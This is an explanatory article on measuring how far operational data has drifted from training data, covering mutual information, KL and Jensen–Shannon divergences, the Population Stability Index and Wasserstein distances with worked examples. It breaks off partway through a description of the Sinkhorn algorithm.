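# Mutual information and Wasserstein distances as measures of how far operational data has moved from training data

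## What does it mean for operational data to move away from training data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A model fits the patterns in its training data, which does not ensure that it will work if the inputs or the correct answers later follow different patterns. Many measures of this shift belong to one of two families. Information-theoretic measures compare how probable the same values are under each distribution. One of them, mutual information, measures how much a data point tells us about whether it came from training or operation. Wasserstein distances, which come from optimal transport theory, measure how far probability mass must be moved to make one distribution match the other.

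Hospitals saw a shift of this kind in the spring of 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sends an alert when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each health system. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the daily number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The change in patients does not by itself show that the model had become worse, and the study did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

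Most shifts have more ordinary causes than a pandemic. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, traced significant shifts to demographics, hospital type, admission route and changes in laboratory assays. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, treats shift as "a planning assumption" for any system with a long service life. Developers have often assumed instead that future inputs will come from the training distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

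### Two distributions, known only through samples

Let P be the training distribution and Q the operational distribution. An engineer doesn't observe either one directly, but has a reference sample from P and a window of recent data points from Q. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), the window at time t holds the last n inputs, and a separate reference set represents normal conditions. These samples are often small. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared reference sets of 1,000 or 2,000 X-ray or retinal images with windows of 100 to 1,000.

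Any distance computed from such samples is an estimate, and even two samples from the same distribution will differ a little. A longer window reduces this noise, but it also mixes old data with new, so a recent change takes longer to show. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) keeps the reference fixed, because a reference that follows the incoming data can absorb a slow drift and hide it.

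*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of cyberattack detection, uses a definition in which every data point has a time stamp and drift exists exactly when the data and the time are statistically dependent. If we replace the time with a source label T, whose values are "training" and "operation", then the training distribution P and the operational distribution Q differ exactly when the data point and T are dependent. Mutual information measures the strength of that dependence.

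### Which part has changed

In supervised learning each data point has an input x and a target y, the answer that the model should give. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the images' brightness and contrast have values that were rare in training.

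Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) describes three diseases whose properties don't change while an epidemic changes how common each is.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relationship between inputs and their correct labels. DataEval's example is a new variant of a vehicle that resembles an existing class but belongs in a different one. The images may look much as they did before, but the boundary the model learned between the classes is now wrong.

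A single shift can fit more than one of these categories. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. A positive result means a 90% chance of disease if half of all patients are sick, but only a 50% chance if one in ten is. This is label shift, because the disease and the test are unchanged, but it also changes p(y|x) and the share of positive results.

For monitoring, these kinds of shift differ in how well an engineer can detect them before the true labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) classes covariate shift as observable without labels, label shift as partly observable and concept shift as unobservable. An experiment in Oda's *What Changed?* (2026) supports this. A detector that looked only at inputs found a covariate shift within 1,000 data points, but it missed the change in every simulated stream where only the labelling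 rule changed. Oda's own monitor used labels and caught those changes, but it had to wait for the labels. When they came 1,000 data points late, it detected the change after 2,300 data points instead of 1,300. A distance between inputs, however refined, therefore cannot rule out concept shift.

### A batch that has moved and a point that looks odd

In training, a numerical feature might follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it follows N(0.5,1) in operation, the same curve has shifted right by half a standard deviation.

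A single reading is not enough to show that the data has moved. A value of 0.5 is ordinary under P, where 31% of points are larger. But an average of 0.5 over a window of 1,000 points is strong evidence of a shift, because the average of 1,000 training points has a standard deviation of only 0.03. Conversely, a single reading of 8 is extremely improbable under P, but in a window of 1,000 otherwise normal points it moves the average by only 0.008, well below that standard deviation.

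Detecting that a population has moved and detecting that a single input is unusual require different tools. DataEval calls the first drift detection and the second out-of-distribution detection, and recommends having both. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that with just one example from operation, the problem becomes anomaly detection. Its experiments on small images also show that a shift can be hard to detect when it affects only a few inputs. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of shifts that affected every image, but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Drift monitors use mutual information and Wasserstein distances to check whether the population has moved.

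### Entropy, KL divergence and total variation

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The surprise of outcome i is −ln pᵢ, which is large for rare outcomes. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.33 nats. For a continuous feature, an integral over the density replaces the sum over outcomes. N(0,1) and N(0.5,1) both have an entropy of about 1.42 nats because shifting a distribution does not change its spread, so comparing their entropies would not detect the shift.

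The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the distributions value by value. If data follow P but an observer expects Q, the observer's average surprise is higher than the entropy of P, and the KL divergence is the excess:

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree. It is infinite if P puts mass where Q has none.

In the example, the log ratio of the two bell curves at x is ((x − 0.5)² − x²)/2 = 0.125 − 0.5x. The average of x under P is 0, so the KL divergence is 0.125 nats. The general formula in *Learning multivariate Gaussians with imperfect advice* (2024) gives the same value. For bell curves with unit variance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means, here 0.5²/2, so doubling the shift would quadruple the divergence.

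Averaging over Q instead of P also gives 0.125, but only because the two curves have equal spread. If the operational data had the same mean of 0 but twice the standard deviation, KL(P‖Q) would be 0.32 nats and KL(Q‖P) would be 0.81 nats. Reports of a KL divergence therefore need to state its direction.

An average of 0.125 nats from one data point is weak evidence, but evidence from independent points adds up. 100 such points from Q supply on average 12.5 nats in favour of Q over P, which corresponds to odds of about 270,000 to 1. That figure assumes an observer who knows both curves exactly, and a monitor does worse because it has to estimate them.

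Total variation is easier to picture. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, and it equals half the area between the two densities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no mass. Two bell curves of equal variance cross exactly once, midway between their means, and *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) uses this fact to reduce the integral to a single comparison. In the example, the curves cross at 0.25. Training data exceed 0.25 with probability 0.40 and operational data with probability 0.60, so the total variation is about 0.20. If a point is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best rule for guessing its origin is to choose "operation" whenever it exceeds 0.25, which is right 60% of the time.

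By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Here the bound is √0.0625 = 0.25, a little above the true value of 0.20.

### Testing whether two samples differ

These figures assume known curves. A distance estimated from samples is almost never exactly zero, even when nothing has changed. A two-sample test checks whether the observed distance is larger than chance would produce. Its null hypothesis is P = Q. The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting this hypothesis when it is true, and power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false.

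A detector's false alarm rate and detection rate (its power) mean little separately. A detector that raises an alarm at random on 5% of days has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 5%. For this reason, *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* counts a detector as valid only if its false alarm rate stays strictly below its detection rate as the samples grow.

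The remaining difficulty is to find out what chance would produce, since that depends on the unknown distribution. A permutation test gets the answer from the data themselves. Zou, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Distributions via Repeatedly Integrated Quantile Metrics*, set out the procedure:

1. Compute the distance between the reference sample and the window.
2. Pool all the points and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
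3. Compute the distance between these two groups.
4. Repeat the reshuffling B times, and count how many of the distances are at least as large as the original one.
5. Add one to this count and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value; raise an alarm if it is at most the chosen level, often 0.05.

With 199 reshuffles, three of which match or exceed the original distance, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. If P = Q, the labels "reference" and "window" carry no information, so the real labelling is equivalent to another random reshuffle and has no more than a 5% chance of ranking among the most extreme 5%. This holds for any distance and any distribution. Zou and colleagues checked it for eight distances, two distributions and five sample sizes, and found false alarm rates between 4.2% and 6.0%, roughly the range expected from simulation error if the true rate is 5%.

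The guarantee requires interchangeable points. In the mammography dataset that Roschewitz and colleagues used, each examination has four images. They reshuffled whole examinations because shuffling related images separately inflates the false alarm rate.

Power has no such guarantee and depends on the distance used, the size and shape of the shift, and the number of points. In the running example, a test at the 5% level that compares the two averages has a power of about 35% with 20 points on each side and 94% with 100. Smaller shifts need far more data to detect. Zou and colleagues also simulated shifts with a typical displacement of under 0.08, on a feature with a spread of a little under 1. With 500 points on each side, the best of four established tests detected these shifts in 45% to 48% of trials. When a test detects no shift, the data may not have moved, or the window may have been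 too short.

### Features, embeddings or outputs

A monitor can apply any of these measures to raw features such as pixel values or laboratory results, to embeddings (the vectors by which a model represents its inputs), or to the model's outputs. Processing the data can shrink the KL divergence and the total variation between P and Q but cannot increase them. Suppose a model flags a case when the feature in the example exceeds 3. It flags 0.13% of cases in training and 0.62% in operation, so the total variation is 0.005 for the outputs, compared with 0.20 for the feature itself.

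Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that a reduced representation can stay fixed while the inputs shift, but they speculated that this would be exceedingly rare unless someone contrived it. In their experiments, tests on a classifier's outputs did best overall. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, however, a test on the outputs of a pneumonia classifier detected fewer than 5% of the shifts, no better than random alarms at the same significance level. Tests on embeddings from networks trained without labels detected 85% of the shifts on average with 250 images, and all of them with 1,000. When they changed how common a disease was, tests on outputs did best and tests on embeddings detected fewer than half of the shifts. The two studies' results probably differ because the noise, rotations and missing classes that Rabanser and colleagues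 simulated directly disturb a classifier's predictions, while a change in patients' sex may not.

More sensitivity is not always an improvement. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* points out that embeddings can move in directions that a classifier's final layer ignores, which triggers alarms about changes that don't affect its predictions. Monitoring outputs can instead miss harmful changes. DataEval offers a monitor that tracks the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which raises no alarm when the lighting changes harmlessly, but also raises none when the classifier is confident and wrong.

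## How does mutual information measure the move?

Suppose an engineer mixes training and operational data in equal amounts, hides the source label T of every data point, and draws one point at random. If the training and operational distributions are the same, the point gives no clue to its origin. The more they differ, the better the engineer can guess. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, build on this idea. They define the size of a shift as the mutual information between a data point and its source label:

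I(xy;T) = H(T) − H(T|xy)

H(T) is the entropy of the source label before the engineer sees the point, and H(T|xy) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. An equivalent formula compares densities:

I(xy;T) = E[ ln( p(x, y|T) / p(x, y) ) ]

The numerator is the point's density under its own source, the denominator is its density under the mixture, and E is the average over the mixture.

In the paper, T marks which data points someone selected for training, so the definition also covers shifts unrelated to time. For example, developers might train a model to predict cholesterol from blood pressure using only patients who complain of chest pain. The model's predictions will then be too high for other people with the same blood pressure.

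### Covariate shift plus concept shift

The factorisation p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) holds within each source and also in the mixture. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the shift splits into two parts:

I(xy;T) = E[ ln( p(x|T) / p(x) ) ] + E[ ln( p(y|x, T) / p(y|x) ) ] = I(x;T) + I(y;T|x)

I(x;T) measures covariate shift, as the information the input alone gives about the source. I(y;T|x) measures concept shift, as the information the target adds once the input is known. Neither term can be negative, so I(x;T) never exceeds their sum.

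In the earlier example of a medical test, let the share of sick patients fall from one half in training to one tenth in operation. With x as the test result and y as the disease, the total shift is 0.102 nats, of which 0.059 is covariate shift and 0.043 is concept shift. The chain rule also allows the split I(y;T) + I(x;T|y). In that case, the whole 0.102 nats is label shift and the second term is zero, since the test works as before. The amount that counts as concept shift therefore depends on the split. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) uses both splits in its bounds on a model's error in a new domain.

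I(y;T|x) compares how targets depend on inputs in training and in operation, so an engineer needs targets from operation to estimate it. In consumer credit, these can take one to three years to arrive. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that no statistic removes the need for them. A statistic computed without targets depends only on the inputs, so if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, the distribution of the statistic does too, however the targets have changed.

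As in Oda's experiment, a change in the labels alone went undetected when Solozobov flipped up to 25% of the default labels in a set of 1.37 million loans. Four label-free monitors gave exactly the same readings as before. Adding noise to the borrowers' incomes and debt ratios changed the readings, but by the same amount whether or not the labels had changed too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) correctly counts shifts in both p(x) and p(y|x) as detectable without labels, but the size of the reading then reflects only the change in the inputs. The missing concept-shift term matters because it sets a lower limit on the sum of any model's errors on the two distributions, as Federici and colleagues prove.

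### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

I(x;T) needs no targets, so it is the part that a label-free monitor can estimate. If both sources have equal shares, the inputs in the mixture follow M, an even blend of P and Q. Averaging the log ratio separately over the two sources gives

I(x;T) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where P and Q now stand for the distributions of the inputs alone. The right-hand side is the definition of the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between P and Q. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, prove this identity for a related problem, in which a classifier tells real pairs of data from scrambled ones, and point out that it holds more generally.

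The identity explains why the JS divergence has a maximum. With equal shares, the source label has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and an input cannot remove more uncertainty than that. A value of ln 2 means that the source can be determined from every input. The JS divergence also stays finite where the KL divergence becomes infinite, because M has mass wherever P or Q does.

In the running example, the probability that a feature value x comes from operation is

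p(operation|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.125 − 0.5x))

This probability is 50% at x = 0.25, where the two bell curves cross, and only 71% at x = 2. Seeing a value of 2 reduces the entropy of the source label from 0.69 to 0.61 nats, and most values reduce it by less. The average remaining entropy is 0.663 nats, so I(x;T) is about 0.030 nats, or 4% of the maximum. The figure is small because it describes a single data point. For small shifts, the JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, which gives 0.031 nats here.

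### The mixing share

Monitors rarely have equal numbers of points from both sources. If a fraction c of the mixture comes from operation, then M = (1 − c)P + cQ, and the information becomes

I(x;T) = (1 − c) KL(P‖M) + c KL(Q‖M)

This is the generalised JS divergence in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024). In the running example, it falls from 0.030 nats at equal shares to 0.011 when operational data make up a tenth of the mixture, and to 0.0012 when they make up a hundredth. P and Q are the same in all three cases, but the uncertainty about the source label T changes. If 99 points in 100 come from training, T has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, and the mutual information cannot exceed that.

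A monitor that compares 9,000 reference points with a window of 1,000 would thus report about a third of the value it would report for samples of equal size. Changing the window length also changes the reading, unless the calculation gives each source a total weight of one half. Another remedy is to divide the mutual information by c. As c shrinks, the result approaches KL(Q‖P), which is 0.125 nats here.

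### Reading the shift from a classifier

These calculations use known densities, which nobody has for images or for records with hundreds of fields. A classifier can take their place:

1. Take equal numbers of points from the reference sample and the window, and attach their source labels.
2. Train a classifier on some of these points to estimate the probability that a point comes from operation.
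3. On the remaining points, compute the classifier's log loss: the average of −ln of the probability that it gave to the correct source.
4. Subtract the log loss from the entropy of T, which is ln 2 for equal shares.

The result is, in expectation, a lower bound on I(x;T). A classifier that output the true probabilities would have an expected log loss of H(T|x), so the subtraction would give I(x;T) exactly. Dorent and colleagues show that any other classifier's expected loss is higher by the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the classifier's. A poor classifier therefore makes the shift look smaller than it is.

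In the running example, the ideal classifier has a log loss of 0.663, so the bound equals the full mutual information of 0.030 nats. A cruder classifier might give operation a probability of 60% when the feature exceeds 0.25 and 40% otherwise. Its log loss is 0.674, and the bound drops to 0.020 nats. If it gave 90% and 10% instead, it would classify every example the same way, but its log loss would rise to 0.99 and the bound would fall to −0.29 nats. That bound is still valid, but it is useless because mutual information is never negative. A low bound can mean that little has changed or that the classifier is weak or overconfident.

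The points in step 3 have to be ones the classifier was not trained on. A flexible model can memorise the source of every point it was trained on, which brings its log loss on those points close to zero. The subtraction would then give nearly 0.69 nats even if the data had not changed. With new points, the guarantee holds on average, but sampling noise can still push a single estimate above the true value.

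The classifier's log loss can also be used to bound the KL divergence from below. The main result of Dorent and colleagues gives the smallest KL divergence possible for a given JS divergence, whatever the distributions. For a JS divergence of 0.030 nats, this minimum is about 0.089 nats, compared with a true KL divergence of 0.125 nats in the example.

Once operational targets are available, an engineer can train a second classifier on inputs and targets together to get a lower bound on the total I(xy;T). Subtracting the bound for the inputs alone gives an estimate of the concept shift. This estimate can be too high or too low because it is the difference between two lower bounds.

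### Features can only lose covariate shift

Let z be anything that a model computes from x alone, such as an embedding or a score. Someone who knows x learns nothing more about the source from z, so x and z together carry the same information about T as x does. Applying the chain rule to the pair gives

I(x;T) = I(z;T) + I(x;T|z)

The last term, I(x;T|z), is the information lost in processing. It cannot be negative, so I(z;T) is at most I(x;T), which is the data-processing inequality. Reversible processing, such as a change of units, loses nothing. If z records only whether the feature in the example exceeds 0.25, it keeps 0.020 of the 0.030 nats, which is why the 60% and 40% classifier could do no better.

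The same inequality applies to the total shift, since replacing x with z cannot increase the information in the pair of input and target. The inequality does not apply to concept shift. Federici and colleagues give an example with two features where dropping one can reduce the concept shift and dropping the other can increase it.

Their cholesterol example shows how this can happen. Suppose recruitment depended only on chest pain and chance. If the model receives both chest pain and blood pressure as inputs, the source label gives no further information about cholesterol, and the whole shift is covariate shift. If the developers leave chest pain out, the relationship between blood pressure and cholesterol differs between the recruited patients and everyone else, which is concept shift. Leaving out the feature moves part of the shift from the term a monitor can estimate without labels to the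 term that requires them.

### The Population Stability Index

Banks had a practical measure of shift long before most of this theory. A bank that lends on the basis of a model's predicted default rates may have to wait a year to compare them with actual defaults. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, describe, banks use the Population Stability Index (PSI) in the meantime to check whether their customers still resemble those in the data behind the model. The analyst divides a feature such as income into bins and compares the share of customers in each bin during development, pᵢ, with the share now, qᵢ:

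PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln( pᵢ / qᵢ )

Multiplying out the bracket gives Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) for the binned distributions. Statisticians call this sum the Jeffreys divergence. Swapping P and Q doesn't change it, so there is no direction to report. The bins don't need an order, so the sum also works for categories such as applications made in a branch, online or by phone.

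Without bins, the sum for the running example would be 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. With ten bins that each hold a tenth of the training data, the PSI is 0.24. With two bins divided at zero it is 0.15, and with a single bin it is always zero. Binning is a form of processing, so the data-processing inequality applies here too, and a PSI is hard to interpret without knowing the bins.

The usual cut-offs make this worse because they disagree. Du Pisanie and colleagues report a rule of thumb that treats a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 as a small change and a higher PSI as a substantial one. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) lists anything above 0.10 as a significant change that requires recalibration. The example's PSI of 0.24 is therefore a small change under the first convention but requires recalibration under the second.

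The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin contains customers in one sample and none in the other, a problem it inherits from the KL divergence. Analysts avoid this by merging bins or setting the infinite term to zero. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the JS divergence for data with small categories because it doesn't need these fixes. For small shifts, the PSI is about eight times the JS divergence, so switching between them mostly means rescaling.

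### Information between inputs and outputs

Researchers who study shift also use a different mutual information, I(x;y), which is the information that inputs carry about outputs within one distribution and does not involve the source label. They can compute it separately for training and operational data and compare the two values. If y is the correct answer, a fall means that the inputs have become less informative about it. If y is the model's own output, the calculation needs no labels, and a fall to zero would mean that the model gives the same answer to every input.

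But I(x;y) can stay constant through a disastrous shift. Suppose the input is a fair coin flip, and the correct answer equals the input in training and its opposite in operation. I(x;y) is ln 2 in both cases, although a model that was always right in training is always wrong in operation. I(xy;T) is also ln 2, its maximum, because we can tell from any pair of input and answer whether it came from training or operation.

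Mutual information can also fall when nothing is wrong with the predictor. In the medical example, the test result carries 0.37 nats about the disease when half of the patients are sick, but only 0.15 nats when one in ten is. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second there is less uncertainty about the disease for it to remove.

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for language models that answer questions about images. If the mutual information between a model's inputs and its responses is 2.0 in general conversation and 1.0 in medicine, that does not necessarily mean the model is worse at medicine, because medical answers may draw on a narrower range of words, which lowers the information that any set of answers can carry. The paper proposes effective mutual information, which subtracts the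 mutual information between the same inputs and a set of reference answers from the model's own figure.

Oh and colleagues tested effective mutual information with four models on 61 shifts, which included blurred images, typing errors and translation into six other languages. They compared it with the win rate, the share of responses that a judge model, GPT-4, preferred to the reference answers. Rank correlations between the two measures ran from 0.65 to 0.79 for artificial shifts and from 0.46 to 0.72 for natural ones. Effective mutual information therefore tracks quality to some extent, though they note that it captures only how relevant a response is to the question. It also requires reference answers from the new domain, so it cannot replace labels when a monitor has none.

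## How does a Wasserstein distance measure the move?

A Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of mass and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, so it depends on how far the mass has to move. The KL divergence, the JS divergence and the PSI ignore how far apart different values are. For example, if an analyst sorts patients' temperatures into bins and some patients change bins, the PSI depends on the new shares but not on whether those patients moved to the next bin or to the far end of the scale.

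In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch at the lowest cost. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich gave the problem its modern form by allowing sand from one place to go to several destinations.

### Couplings

A coupling is a complete plan for the move. For every pair of values x and y, it specifies how much of P's mass at x goes to y. The amounts leaving x must add up to the mass that P has there, and the amounts arriving at y must add up to the mass that Q has there. In other words, a coupling is a joint distribution γ(x, y) whose marginals are P and Q. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest one:

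W_p(P, Q) = min over γ of ( ∫ d(x, y)^p dγ(x, y) )^(1/p)

Here d is the ground metric, the distance between individual data points. With p = 1, the result is the average distance the mass travels. With p = 2, the formula takes the square root of the average squared distance, which gives longer moves more weight, and W2 is never smaller than W1.

*Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) shows why the plan must be able to split mass. Suppose all of P's mass is at 0, and half of Q's is at −1 and half at 1. Monge's version gives each location a single destination, so it has no solution. A coupling can send half the mass each way, and W1 is 1.

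Wasserstein distances are symmetric, are zero only when P and Q agree, and obey the triangle inequality. If W1 is 0.3 between the training data and last month's data, and 0.2 between last month's and this month's, this month's data are at most 0.5 from the training data, a guarantee that the KL divergence doesn't provide. For a single feature, W1 and W2 are in the feature's own units, such as years or degrees, whereas information measures are in nats.

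### Matching sorted values

If a training sample is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and an operational sample is {2, 3, 4, 5, 11}, each point carries a fifth of its sample's mass. Matching the values in sorted order moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 11. The distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, so the average is 10/5 = 2. Matching in reverse order, with 1 going to 11 and 5 going to 2, gives an average of 3.6.

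For one-dimensional data, matching training and operational values in sorted order minimizes the sum of any convex function of the distance each value moves. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) proves this by swapping pairs. If a transport plan sends the smaller of two training values to the larger of two operational values, swapping the destinations never increases the sum. Repeated swaps lead to the sorted order.

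More than one plan can achieve the minimum mean distance that defines W1. The four shared values in the example could stay where they are while 1 moves to 11, which also gives a mean distance of 10/5 = 2. W1 therefore can't distinguish a small move of every point from a large move of one point. Squaring the distances separates the two plans. The sorted plan has a mean squared distance of 40/5 = 8 and the other plan has 100/5 = 20, so W2 is √8, or about 2.8. The move from 5 to 11 contributes 36 of the 40.

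### The quantile formula

For two samples of n points each, sorted matching gives

W_p^p = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|^p

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values. The i-th smallest of n values is the sample's quantile at level i/n. As n grows, the sum becomes an integral over all levels u from 0 to 1:

W_p^p = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)|^p du

F_P is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of P's mass at or below a given value. Its inverse, F_P⁻¹, is the quantile function. The formula also works for samples of unequal size. With 1,000 reference points and a window of 100, each window point receives the mass of ten consecutive reference points.

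In the running example, every quantile of N(0.5,1) is 0.5 above the same quantile of N(0,1), so W1 and W2 are both 0.5. Doubling the shift would double both distances but quadruple the KL divergence. If the operational data instead kept a mean of 0 but had twice the standard deviation, points in the tails would move much further than points near the centre. W1 would then be 0.80 and W2 would be 1.

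W1 is also the area between the two cumulative distribution functions:

W1 = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt

This follows from counting the mass that crosses each threshold t. If P has 60% of its mass below t and Q has 40%, at least 20% of the mass has to cross t. Adding up the crossings over all thresholds gives the total distance travelled. In the five-point case, the gap between the functions is 0.2 everywhere from 1 to 11, so the distance is again 0.2 × 10 = 2.

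### W1 as the largest difference in means

The same distance has a second definition that doesn't mention transport. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem gives W1 as the largest difference in means that any such function can show:

W1(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of ( E_Q[f(x)] − E_P[f(x)] )

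One half of the proof is short. Under any coupling, the difference in the means of a 1-Lipschitz function f is the average of f(y) − f(x) over the moves from x to y. Each f(y) − f(x) is at most the length of the move, so the difference in means is at most the average length of the moves. The other half, which Chewi and colleagues also prove, is that the largest difference in means over all such functions equals the smallest average length over all couplings.

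This gives a way to check an answer. In the five-point case, the function f(x) = x has a mean of 3 in training and 5 in operation, so W1 is at least 2. The sorted plan moves the points an average distance of 2, so W1 is also at most 2 and the sorted plan is optimal. When only the spread doubles, the mean of f(x) = x does not change, but the mean of f(x) = |x| changes by 0.80, the full W1 distance.

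The theorem matters for model performance because a model's loss is a function of the input. Suppose the expected loss of a fixed model changes by at most 2 per unit of the feature. Half of that loss is 1-Lipschitz, so in the running example the mean loss in operation can exceed the mean loss in training by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, provided there is no concept shift. W1 limits the change in the mean of every 1-Lipschitz function, so an engineer doesn't need to know in advance which inputs the model handles badly.

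### Gaussians and the Fréchet distance

With several features, there is no sorted order to match, and W2 rarely has a formula. Gaussian distributions are the main exception. If P and Q are Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

W2² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

The first term is the squared distance between the means, and the second measures the difference in spread and correlation. For one feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². This gives 0.5² in the running example and 1² when the standard deviation doubles. The optimal plan moves each point by a linear stretch and a shift.

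Researchers who build image generators use this formula to compare generated images with real ones. They pass both sets through a neural network, fit a Gaussian to each set of embeddings and compute W2² between the Gaussians. The result is called the Fréchet distance, or the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) when the network is the image classifier Inception. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces the name to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), researchers now apply the same method to embeddings of video and protein structures. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) uses it to score drift between baseline data and each new window. These scores usually leave out the final square root, so the running example would score 0.25, and a shift twice as large would score 1.

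The Fréchet distance only compares means and covariances. Suppose a feature follows N(0,1) in training, but in operation half of its values are −1 and the other half are 1. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero. The true W2 is 0.64, more than in the running example. *FLD+* (2024) describes a similar case, where the distance is zero between a mixture of four Gaussians and a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance.

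The Gaussian formula never overestimates the true W2 between two distributions. A large Fréchet distance that isn't sampling noise therefore means that the embeddings have moved, but a small one doesn't rule out a change in their shape.

A short window may also contain too few points to estimate a covariance matrix of full rank. *MIND* (2026) points out that this requires more points than dimensions. Inception embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, so with a window of 1,000 images, the estimated variance would be zero in more than half of the directions.

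### Slicing

Without the Gaussian assumption, computing the distance requires a search for the optimal plan. For n points in each sample, the plan is a table of n² amounts, and the search is a linear program. Nguyen puts the standard exact method at n³ log n operations, compared with n log n for sorting a single feature.

The sliced Wasserstein distance replaces the hard problem with many easy ones:

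1. Draw a random direction, by drawing a vector of independent N(0,1) values and dividing it by its length.
2. Project every point of both samples onto this direction, which turns each point into a single number.
3. Sort the two sets of numbers and compute W_p^p between them.
4. Repeat for L directions, average the results, and take the p-th root.

Computing the sliced distance along L random directions takes about L(dn + n log n) operations for samples of n points in d dimensions. For two samples of 1,000 embeddings with 768 dimensions, 100 directions need on the order of 80 million operations, and the exact method needs about 10 billion. The error from using random directions shrinks as 1/√L. The sliced distance also needs far fewer data points than the exact one in high dimensions.

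With all directions included, the sliced distance is zero only if P and Q are the same, so in principle it can detect any difference between them. But its values are smaller than the ordinary distance's. Suppose the feature in the running example is one of 100 independent features and the other 99 don't change. W2 is still 0.5, but most random directions are nearly at right angles to the shift, so the sliced W2 is only 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Checking that feature alone would give 0.5. An alarm threshold set for one version of the distance therefore won't work for the other.

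### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Another approach keeps the full problem but makes it smoother. In 2013 Marco Cuturi proposed adding a term that rewards plans with high entropy, which spread the mass from each point over many destinations. If λ is the weight of this term, the best plan has a simple form that the Sinkhorn algorithm can find by rescaling a table:

1. Compute the cost Cᵢⱼ of moving mass from reference point i to window point j, and fill a table with the values exp(−Cᵢⱼ/λ).
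2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it add up to the mass of its reference point.
3. Multiply each column by whatever factor makes it add up to the mass of its window point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both correct. The table is now the plan.

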